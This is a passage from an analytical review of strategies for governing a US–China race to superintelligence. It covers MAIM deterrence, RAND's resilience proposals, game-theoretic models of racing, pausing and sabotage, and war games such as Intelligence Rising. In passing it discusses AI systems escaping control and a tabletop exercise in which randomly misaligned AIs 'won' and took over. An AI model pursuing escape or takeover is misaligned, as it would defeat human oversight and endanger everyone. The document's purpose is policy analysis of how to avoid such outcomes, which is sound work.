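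In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer qualified support on similar grounds. They think deterrence could hold back the most advanced systems for a while, giving researchers and governments time to improve alignment methods and prepare society. They think it would be most valuable if an AI catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage looked imminent and other safeguards were weak. But they do not expect it to halt progress permanently, because algorithms and chips would keep improving, and developers could eventually pass the present frontier without the huge data centres that make good targets.

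They also warn that the regime could become more violent as security improves. States will protect their most important AI projects better, perhaps with AI systems that find and repair software flaws. If spies and hackers can no longer get in, missiles will be the only threat left. A government might then wrongly conclude that a data centre was training the most advanced model yet, fire on it, and risk a nuclear war. Such a mistake becomes more likely if some decision-makers do not share the beliefs MAIM rests on, since they won't understand why their work alarms others.

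If Rendall and colleagues are right that nuclear powers would hesitate to strike each other, a well-protected project might proceed. The threat would then have delayed it only for as long as the protection took to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that a race, like a regime of deterrence, would raise the danger of nuclear escalation, and they cannot say which would raise it more.

The RAND critics Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr are more pessimistic. They predicted that governments would scrutinise each other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War because it depends on someone striking first. A builder that finishes before it is attacked may also be able to prevent the attack, so both sides have a reason to hurry.

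Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the pursuit of superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that states already have reason to attack one another's projects, and that clear escalation ladders, continuing talks and inspections would make mistaken attacks less likely. This is a good defence if the alternative is an unmanaged race, but it does not settle how MAIM compares with a working agreement, under which a worried government could send inspectors before it had to choose between attacking and waiting.

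### Restraint and resilience as alternatives

Mazarr's own proposal reverses MAIM. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would gather as much intelligence as it could about AI progress elsewhere and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, each would make itself harder to harm by dispersing and defending its data centres, building in spare capacity, and preparing the rest of society for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems that escape control. Mazarr calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium".

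The proposal depends on a different forecast from MAIM's. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and much faster in some fields than in others. Discoveries would still have to be tested and factories built, so no single moment would give one state absolute superiority. He writes that most reports suggest Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual. If so, neither side has much reason to launch a preventive attack, and a doctrine that encourages one creates a danger that would otherwise be small.

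Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that the country can ride out the transition to AGI whatever form it takes. They say the strategy is meant neither to win the race to AGI nor to restrict its pace.

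MAIM depends on data centres being visible and exposed, whereas the RAND proposals for resilience would hide, disperse or harden them. Wildeford and Delaney mention a more aggressive version in which the United States could harden its projects, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation against any attack. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm coordination, and note that it would preserve the option of a decisive American victory.

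Mazarr's promises of restraint cover only attacks, so frontier development could continue. If progress is as gradual as he expects, governments may have time to deal with its dangers as they appear. If a recursion produced a sudden leap, the same preparations would hinder anyone trying to stop it. They would also make a later halt harder to negotiate, because a country that had spent years dispersing its data centres would struggle to gather its chips in declared facilities, as the November 2025 draft treaty requires.

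## Mathematical models of racing, pausing and sabotage

Each government's choice between holding back and pressing on depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, makes both sides' reasoning explicit. A theorist lists the players and their options, then assigns each player a number, called a payoff, for how much it values the outcome of each combination of choices. The theorist then looks for an equilibrium, a combination in which neither player could do better by changing only its own choice.

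A game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium may be bad for everyone. It is stable only in the sense that neither player has a reason to change its choice if the other doesn't. Which outcomes are stable depends on the payoffs, and nobody has measured how much a government would value superintelligence or fear a catastrophe. The numbers in these models are therefore mostly assumptions, and the models are useful for finding out which assumptions a halt or a regime of threats would require.

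### How payoffs produce a race

One of the simplest models comes from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by three RAND researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025). Two identical countries choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI and receive *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which covers the harm from loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

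Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. Two cautious countries each have an expected prize of 60. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%, which adds 16 to its expected prize, but it also incurs the cost *c*. In general, the added prize is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the result depends on whether *c* is larger than that.

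| Choices | Payoffs if *c* = 10 | Payoffs if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for it, 34 for the other | 46 for it, 14 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When *c* is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50, although both would get 60 if both were cautious. When *c* is 30, mutual caution is an equilibrium because neither country gains by abandoning it. But mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because a country that slowed down alone would get 14 instead of 30. This is a coordination game, since each country wants to match the other.

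In this model, a greater fear of catastrophe therefore makes a joint halt possible but never makes it attractive to halt alone. Once one country has accelerated, both face the full danger whatever the other country does. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption matters. If two reckless projects were more dangerous than one, a country could reduce the danger somewhat by slowing down alone.

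They also let the countries choose their pace repeatedly, with a chance *p* that any round passes without AGI. A round without AGI still brings returns from ordinary AI. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual caution is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*,

where *C* is a cautious country's return per round and *F* is the return of a country that accelerates alone. In the example with *c* = 10, the expression in square brackets is 6. If nine rounds in ten pass without AGI, caution has to pay only about 0.7 more per round than accelerating. If half of them do, it has to pay 6 more. Restraint is easiest to sustain while AGI seems remote, which is also when governments have least reason to negotiate about it.

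### Sabotage as an equilibrium

The countries in that model can only change their own pace. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, models the United States and China as players that can also sabotage each other. In the first version, which they play once, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

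Root then adds three complications: "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes. Each strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The outlook improves only in the last version, where risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation accumulate and could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

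This seems to support MAIM, since both states have a reason to sabotage, but it also raises a serious objection. MAIM's threat is supposed to make attacks rare, whereas in a mutual-sabotage equilibrium both sides attack. And a threat can restrain a builder only if the builder can avoid attack by holding back. Suppose that two states get 3 each if they leave each other alone and 1 each if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim nothing. Each gains from sabotage even when its rival has crossed no red line. The builder can then expect an attack whether or not it starts a recursion, so the threat gives it no reason to refrain. Sabotage would damage both programmes and might delay superintelligence, but neither government would have decided to stop.

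A defender of MAIM could answer that states interact repeatedly, so each can leave the other's data centres alone on condition that the other does the same and stays behind the line. Such bargains can hold between patient players who do not know when the game will end. Abraham and colleagues examine a "grim trigger", in which both countries stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. It works if AGI is unlikely in any given round and both countries do better by staying cautious than by racing. But AGI arrives only once and ends the game, so the threat of later punishment weakens as AGI approaches. Since repetition makes matters worse in Root's model, MAIM's defenders cannot assume that repetition will keep sabotage an unused threat.

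Any model with pre-emptive strikes must also assume that governments would launch them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that they would, and add that leaders who do not take superintelligence seriously will also underestimate the danger of losing control of it. In a model, such leaders would expect less harm from a catastrophe and see less reason to strike.

### How bad a catastrophe would have to look

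Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how much a state would have to fear losing control before a moratorium served its own interest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their model has a leader and a laggard, and each chooses once between racing and pausing. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance that its system causes a catastrophe for everyone, and if the winner has paused, there is no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. *C* can be greater than 1, which means the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of a safe win.

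A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^*B*. Here *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *s* is the 85% chance that a racer's system is safe and *σ* measures uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. With *σ* at 0.1, racing alone turns an even contest into an 82% chance of victory. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state then pauses alongside a pausing rival if

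*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^−*B*)*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and it pauses even while the rival races if

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

The leader's rival is unlikely to win, so *q* is small and the leader's thresholds are low. For the laggard it is the reverse. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), the formulas give these values of *C*:

| Leader's chance when both choose alike | Leader pauses if laggard does | Laggard pauses if leader does | Leader pauses even if laggard races | Laggard pauses even if leader races |
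|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 88% | always | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Between equals, the only equilibrium below 1.6 is a race. From 1.6 to 8.9, racing together and pausing together are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. When the leader has an 88% chance, it pauses at values from 1.4 to 3.6 while the laggard races to overtake it, a world Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.6, the laggard prefers to pause too. In this model, the leader is easier to persuade than the laggard, so a moratorium needs terms that the weaker power will accept.

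A smaller prize helps by lowering the first threshold. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the threshold between equals falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty *σ* has nearly the same effect. Roussel and colleagues add that governments' fear of losing control seems to be rising, citing open letters, polls and international summits. These are signs of concern, but they do not measure how a government would weigh catastrophe against victory.

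The model's results depend heavily on its definition of a pause. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its system is perfectly safe. This resembles the careful restart at the end of a halt more than the halt itself. If a pause removed only part of the danger, a state would gain less by joining it.

This model does not include sabotage, but it is easy to add. If rivals could disrupt a racing state enough to halve *B*, the threshold for a joint pause between equals would again fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. If they could remove the advantage of racing entirely, a joint pause would be stable however little the states feared a catastrophe. Threats could therefore make up for a lack of fear, but only if they targeted racing states and spared those that paused, which they do not do in a mutual-sabotage equilibrium.

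### When a shared disaster fails to deter

Fear plays almost no part in the equilibrium that Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives. Two states are already racing, and each decides when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy ends the game. Its system is safe with probability *π* and is then worth *V*. Otherwise both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them *D*. The first state also pays an investment cost *I*, and the second receives a share *S* of the prize. Their expected payoffs are

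first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares going first with going second. The size of the disaster therefore does not affect the state's choice.

Suppose that the loser gets nothing, *π* is 80%, *D* is 200 and *I* is 10. Going first is then better than going second when *V* is above 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. If *D* doubles, the upper value rises to 112.5 and the lower one stays the same. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that doesn't strike avoids the disaster, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

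Beliefs about safety can strengthen the incentive to race. A state that thinks its own system is 80% safe and its rival's 70% safe calculates that going first will prevent an expected loss of 20. It has more reason to hurry if the potential disaster is worse. Tan concludes that a limited accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys. If *V* is 40, which is inside the suicide region, going first is worth −18 and going second −40, but both states get zero if neither deploys. This is the coordination game again, since each state would deploy if it were sure its rival was about to, but not if it trusted the rival to wait. Tan similarly says that Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to race, while his own states are already racing and assume the rival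 will accelerate.

Verification can make this race safer early on but more dangerous near the end. As long as inspections confirm that the rival is far from AGI, the leader can put safety first. Near the end, the same openness lets a laggard see that it is about to lose everything, and it may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan therefore proposes combining verification with a guaranteed share of the prize for the loser. In the numerical example, this share would have to reach about 44% to prevent deployment from happening earlier than a planner acting for both states would choose.

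MAIM and a negotiated halt both involve inspection, but at different stages. A halt with low limits would keep both powers in the early stage, where openness is calming. MAIM lets ordinary development continue, so it brings them to the late stage. But it also gives the laggard an option that Tan's model leaves out, stopping the rival instead of deploying first, and this is perhaps the best argument for MAIM from these models. In the example with *V* at 40, a state that could prevent its rival's deployment more than 55% of the time would do better to wait, if the sabotage provoked no retaliation and had no other downside.

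### The shrinking response window

An agreement that keeps states in the calm early stage still has to last, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that time alone can undermine a pause even if both sides comply. In the paper's scenario, a follower is six months behind a leader. Both stop improving their AI models but keep acquiring chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumed development on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. That is longer than its six-month lag because it had been getting 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. After a year of the pause, the gap is the same, but the follower has four times as much computing power and could catch up in 8.6 months.

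These months are the leader's response window, the time in which it can detect the breakout and resume development before it loses the lead. To find out how long a window the agreement needs, Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for a mutual pause, 3.2 for a successful breakout, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. A cheat that the other side catches in time ends up in the race. Cheating then stops being worthwhile if the chance of detection is at least

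(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

If inspectors uncover breakouts at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of finding one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^−*mw*. This chance reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383, so halving the window requires doubling *m*. Inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27*m*, and a country will accept them only if this reduction is no more than the 1.5 it gains from a pause over a race. This limits *m* to 0.0556, so the window must be at least 6.89 months for the chance of detection to reach 32%.

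| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the pause after paying for it | Better than a race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but neither country would be willing to pay for them.

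The date when cooperation ends depends considerably on the terms and the assumptions. In the example, if both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, the risk of catastrophe under the pause falls from 10% to 6.8%. The pause becomes more valuable, the necessary window shrinks to 5.4 months, and cooperation holds until month 25.5.

| Change to the example | Cooperation holds until |
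|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Verified matched safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Rivals start equal, and the equivalent of 12 months' full-speed progress is decisive | Month 12.4 |

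With cheaper monitoring, the agreement does not break down at month 31.8, because the pause in the example is due to end at month 36 and a breakout begun from month 31.8 onward could not succeed before the scheduled restart. Even so, all these periods are short. Gan compares them with the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might need to last decades.

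Gan says that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The values that the countries place on survival and control are not based on evidence. In the example, being overtaken also counts as a decisive loss, even though a leader that waited out the whole pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time, and a would-be cheat holds back only because the gamble is no better than complying.

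Of Gan's assumptions, the most important for a negotiated halt is that computing power keeps growing. In Gan's equations, the window stops shrinking if that growth stops, and the draft treaty of November 2025 would let governments cap chip production. The shrinking window is therefore mainly an argument against pauses that halt model development without limiting chips. Even with chips limited, the window would still shrink, though more slowly, if someone secretly found better algorithms.

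### The same clock applied to MAIM

Gan's game does not include sabotage; players respond to a breakout by resuming development. Any implication of the clock for MAIM is therefore an inference from the model, not one of its results.

Under MAIM, the response window would be the time between the start of a recursion and a decisive advantage, during which a rival has to notice the recursion and stop it. MAIM doesn't limit chips, so a recursion that starts later would run on more of them. For equal rivals, Gan calculates that a 12-month window shrinks to 7.0 months after a year and 3.9 after two, even if nobody improves their models in the meantime. Under MAIM, companies would keep improving them. In the full-speed version of the scenario, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and only three months to go the rest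 of the way. A rival that needed four months to confirm its suspicions and climb the escalation ladder would be able to act in time at first, but not later.

The clock may be less dangerous to MAIM than to a pause. A saboteur only has to disable the builder's project, rather than catch up with it, and a missile or a cyberattack can disable it in much less than four months. Destroying chips also turns the clock back. And the AI progress that speeds up a recursion may produce better tools for spying and hacking. If the inference is right, the visibility and the ability to attack that Barnett and Scher consider essential to a regime of sabotage would have to keep improving for as long as chips and models did. The graduated response would probably have to be abandoned, since each year would leave less time for it.

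The example's payoffs can also be used to compare sabotage with Gan's penalty, a renewed race. If the leader sabotages a secret project and the pause then continues, the cheat returns to a payoff of 2.5, less the 0.6 it wasted on development. That leaves it with 1.9, instead of the 1.0 it would get from a renewed race. Deterring it would require a 54% chance of detection instead of 32%, and a window of 13.9 months. Only 12 months are available on the first day, so the agreement could never start. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made the same objection to MAIM, that a sabotaged builder is hardly worse off than one that never tried.

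Sabotage has an advantage over restarting the race as a punishment when a race would be most dangerous. Gan also tests the model with the scenario's estimate that a race would end in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then prefer waiting to joining the race, so nobody would believe its threat to restart. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A state that could disable the secret project could punish the cheat without entering the race. An agreement that provides for both sabotage and restarting would thus be more robust than one that relies on either alone.

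### Reassuring a rival

The builder could also try to remove its rival's motive for attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. The United States knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not, and the rival may start a preventive war if it fears that the United States is aggressive. The rival looks for a signal that only a restrained country would send.

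In many disputes a state can show that it is sincere by making a sacrifice that an insincere state would not make. Patell and Guest find that this does not work here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to a restrained country and 150 to an aggressive one, which also gains the chance to dominate everyone else. The aggressive country would match any sacrifice the restrained one was willing to make, so the rival could not tell which kind it faced. The result depends on the assumption that AI could make domination almost free of risk.

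Penalties for breaking a commitment are more promising because they fall only on a country that turns aggressive. But they would have to outweigh the gains from domination, and a country with overwhelming power may no longer care about its reputation. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States place assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its commitment. More speculatively, it could build AI systems that are unable or unwilling to help it overpower other nations, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably or prove it to an adversary. A later government might also break a commitment that an earlier one made sincerely.

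The conclusion is less bleak when the rival is uncertain. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 50% chance that it would then turn on its rivals. Multiplied together, these put the danger at 15%. If the rival would go to war over anything above 10%, the United States only has to lower the last estimate to 30%, which reduces the danger to 9%.

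Reassurance would not stop the United States from building superintelligence. If it worked, it could weaken MAIM as a barrier, because a rival that no longer feared domination would have less reason to sabotage the project. The danger of losing control would remain. A verified halt depends much less on promises, because while neither side builds the system, each can check what the other is doing now and does not have to guess how it would behave with overwhelming power.

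### Shared findings and missing evidence

The models differ in their mathematics and their authors' sympathies, but the size of the winner's advantage matters a great deal in all of them. Restraint is easier when second place is tolerable, whether the modeller expresses this as *A* − *B*, *W* or *S*, and Root's wonder weapons make competition worse for the same reason. Several of the models also have two stable outcomes. Gan proves that mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when an affordable agreement would hold. So a halt can be in both countries' interest and still not happen, because each has to believe that the other will take part. Most of the authors propose verification to create that belief, although Tan warns that it may have the opposite effect near the end of the race.

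None of the models represents MAIM as Hendrycks and his co-authors propose it, with a red line at recursion, a ladder of responses and freedom to develop AI below the line. Root comes closest by including sabotage, but both sides practise it in equilibrium, so the result doesn't test a threat that neither side wants to carry out. None of the models compares MAIM with a negotiated halt within one game, so the comparisons above depend on extending models beyond their original purpose. The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker, although companies do most of the building, and Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration facing an election may act against the country's long-term interest.

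The models' most important limitation is that modelers must assume the payoffs. A government that thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as victory would be good is playing a different game from one that thinks it would be ten times as bad, and mathematics cannot determine which view the government in Washington or Beijing holds.

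## War games and tabletop exercises

In a war game, people make the choices that a mathematical model would calculate from assumed payoffs. Players take the parts of governments or companies, receive a scenario and decide what to do. A tabletop exercise is a short war game, usually lasting a few hours. Nobody has to put a number on how much Beijing fears a catastrophe, because the people playing Beijing use their own judgment. But someone, usually the facilitator or the game's designer, still has to decide the consequences of the players' choices, such as what happens when one team attacks another's data centre.

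### Attacks by the side that is losing

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game had 8 to 12 players in four teams, which represented the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. The players included students, insurers, think-tank researchers and staff of AI companies. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

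Each turn represents two years. A team divides its research capacity among projects and chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything from a treaty to an invasion. It commits to these without knowing what the other teams have chosen, and can keep its own choices secret. The facilitator then resolves everything at once, taking into account each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber strength. The final stage of research is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

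In "quite a few games", the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In a typical case, China and Tencent discovered that Alphabet was pursuing the final stage and launched a joint cyber operation to halt or steal the work. Some conflicts became wars, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the side in second place feels justified in attacking because, without a treaty that protects other states' autonomy, it sees the leader's success as a threat to its existence. Even when the leader worked carefully on safety, losing states still started conflicts to avoid living under an adversary's values.

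These games support half of the argument for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that a threatened state will intervene, and many players did. They also predict that a builder will foresee the attack and hold back, but in these games the leaders kept building until they were attacked. The games are only weak evidence against this second prediction, because all 43 took place before the paper was published and the players had no doctrine of red lines and escalation ladders to follow. The two-year turns also left little room for gradual escalation, which a government might carry out in weeks. And a facilitator is more likely to remember an attack than a project that a team dropped for fear of one.

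War never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres, deprived the teams of researchers and safety work, and gave the survivors a strong reason to deploy their systems in a hurry. A strike meant to prevent a loss of control could therefore make one more likely if it left any advanced project running.

Attacks on the chip supply had a more limited effect, slowing AI progress without stopping it. In around a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize the factories of TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. This set American companies back considerably, because they could buy only from factories elsewhere. It sometimes helped China, if it could restart production. In other games China blockaded the island. These disruptions also increased mistrust, even when the teams contained the crisis.

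### How much damage the rules allow

MIRI's essay on deterrence describes a similar pattern for covert sabotage. Its author had seen two series of exercises, AI 2027 and "Superintelligence Rising" (probably Intelligence Rising). The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. This arrangement was stable, much like the mutual sabotage in Root's model. The author had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even missile strikes halted AI development.

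The essay acknowledges that the sample is limited, but doesn't give the number of games. If one of the series is Intelligence Rising, the essay's evidence overlaps with that of Gruetzemacher and colleagues, so the two reports should not count as independent confirmation.

A larger sample would not remove the main difficulty, which is that the rules largely determine whether sabotage can halt a project. In Intelligence Rising, a blockade lowers the other team's research capacity. A team with less capacity works more slowly, but it goes on working unless the facilitator reduces its capacity to nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs 12 units of research and its team completes 3 units a turn:

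| Research lost to sabotage each turn | Turns needed to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| 1 unit | 6 |
| 2 units | 12 |
| 3 units | Never |

Whether sabotage slows AI or halts it in a war game depends on how much progress the designer assumes is lost. A loss of 1 unit only slows AI, while a loss of 3 halts it. With a loss of 2, the result depends on the length of the game, because a project that looks blocked after six turns would have succeeded after twelve. This assumption also affects how people play. If players learn that attacks will delay them only slightly, they have no reason to be deterred, and their persistence then reflects the designer's estimate more than how governments would behave.

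A facilitator's rulings can also shape the politics of a game. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Many experts might agree, but the moderator supplied the link between export controls and war, so an invasion that followed would not show that the Chinese players had found the controls intolerable.

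Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The three facilitators whose experience they report also helped design the game and wrote the study, and they say they pushed its stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They relied mostly on memory, with written records from only 17 of the 43 games, and had often exchanged impressions before comparing their conclusions.

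### Agreements, cheating and late negotiations

Only a few games of Intelligence Rising produced an agreement to slow AI down or develop it jointly. When one did, the facilitator could run a "defection check", asking each party in secret whether it was complying or trying to cheat. Cheating was harder if the parties had put more effort into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated anyway. In one game, the team playing Microsoft signed a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until the necessary safety research was complete, then secretly kept advancing them.

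Many negotiations began only near the end, when one side was about to succeed, and under that pressure players usually failed to find terms that satisfied both governments. American elections also upset agreements. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, other teams often felt they could no longer rely on American commitments, although players differed widely in how they portrayed the new president. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, teams had the best chances when they recognised the danger early, built trust over years and then concluded a treaty with rigorous verification of both states and companies.

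In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team ever took it, though many players were well aware of the risks. This suggests that fear of losing control may not be enough to stop a project. The format may partly explain the result, however. The rules define what counts as victory, and a game lasts between four and five hours on average, so players who are about to win, or who break a treaty in the last turn, know that they will not have to live with the consequences.

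A pause succeeded in one of two exercises by AI Futures Project that a participant later described. In the first game, the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the participant expects it to be. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had these qualities and regarded both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable. It failed to stop the race, and the AIs won easily. Another player controlled the AIs, whose goals were drawn at random from a mix of aligned and misaligned ones.

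The participant attributed the difference to what each government could expect without a deal. The United States was ahead in computing power, so it would probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China would therefore accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. When China made the proposal, it had nothing that a determined American government wanted. Even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it, for fear of opposing the United States.

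This seems to contradict the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the leader is easier to persuade than the laggard. Both can be right if the leader's fear of catastrophe matters more than its lead. In the first game, the leading power was frightened and had the means to get others to cooperate. In the second, it was not frightened enough, and a weaker state's diplomacy could not make up for that.

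Threats of force, which MAIM relies on, might have given China the leverage it lacked. An organiser thought China could have played more aggressively, but the scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time. In the second game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power, but the AIs still won.

The strikes also made Taiwan's chip factories more valuable, which MAIM's supporters would need to plan for. Suppose the world's AI chips equal 25 months of Taiwanese production, so that one month's output adds 4% to the stock. If missiles destroy three quarters of the chips, a month's output adds 16% to what remains, and whoever controls the factories can replace everything lost in about 19 months. An attack on data centres could therefore shift the contest to the factories, and would have to extend to them to halt superintelligence.

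Two games cannot show that an American pause would work or that a Chinese one would fail. Which government led, what goals the AIs had and what the players decided could all have affected the results. The first game was also similar to Plan A, the course that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends. Plan A drew partly on tabletop exercises, so the success of a similar plan in another exercise by the same organisation adds only a little support. Plan A delays superintelligence until 2040, makes AI research public, and has governments deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". Because it combines an agreement with a threat to destroy computing power, its success would not show that an agreement can work without threats.

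### American officials and a rival's project

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, the participants all play senior American officials who must recommend a response to the president, while another role-player leads the discussion as national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario named Two Moonshots. The scenario begins with intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

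Participants often wanted to speed up American AI through investment and looser energy regulation, and they discussed giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about how to treat China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended countering its progress or accelerating America's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an entente.

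Participants' beliefs about the first-mover advantage strongly influenced their choices. Those who thought the first state to build AGI would gain such an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. These beliefs also affected how seriously participants considered measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. The game-theoretic models also depend heavily on the size of this advantage, the gap between first and second place. Officials in the exercises had to guess its size within a two-hour session, and they wanted the government to be able to assess it quickly.

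The mixed response casts some doubt on MAIM, because news of a Chinese dash for AGI is close to what is supposed to trigger a threat of sabotage, yet one natural reaction was to build faster. If a government responds to a rival's project mainly by accelerating its own, both sides move towards the red line. Other participants found an entente appealing, which suggests that the same news could lead to a negotiated halt, provided that the officials involved feared AI itself as well as China.

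Everyone in Two Moonshots was on the American side, so China's behaviour was scripted. The exercise can show how officials might argue over a threat, but not whether the threat would change a Chinese decision. Girven, writing for the RAND team after 52 runs of nine scenarios, says the goal is preparedness, not prediction. Role-play is reasonable for that purpose because it can bring up options that planners had overlooked, such as giving companies classified data, and it shows what information officials would need before acting.

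One such need is to know who is responsible for an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on another scenario, in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack, found that participants needed reliable attribution to shape the international response. Covert sabotage under MAIM could create the same uncertainty. A government whose data centre failed might suspect a foreign state, its own AI or an ordinary fault, and a wrong guess could lead it to retaliate against an innocent country.

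Opponents can misread even an openly sent signal. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Swaine writes about relations between the two countries in general, but MAIM's escalation ladder would require them to read each other's moves correctly.

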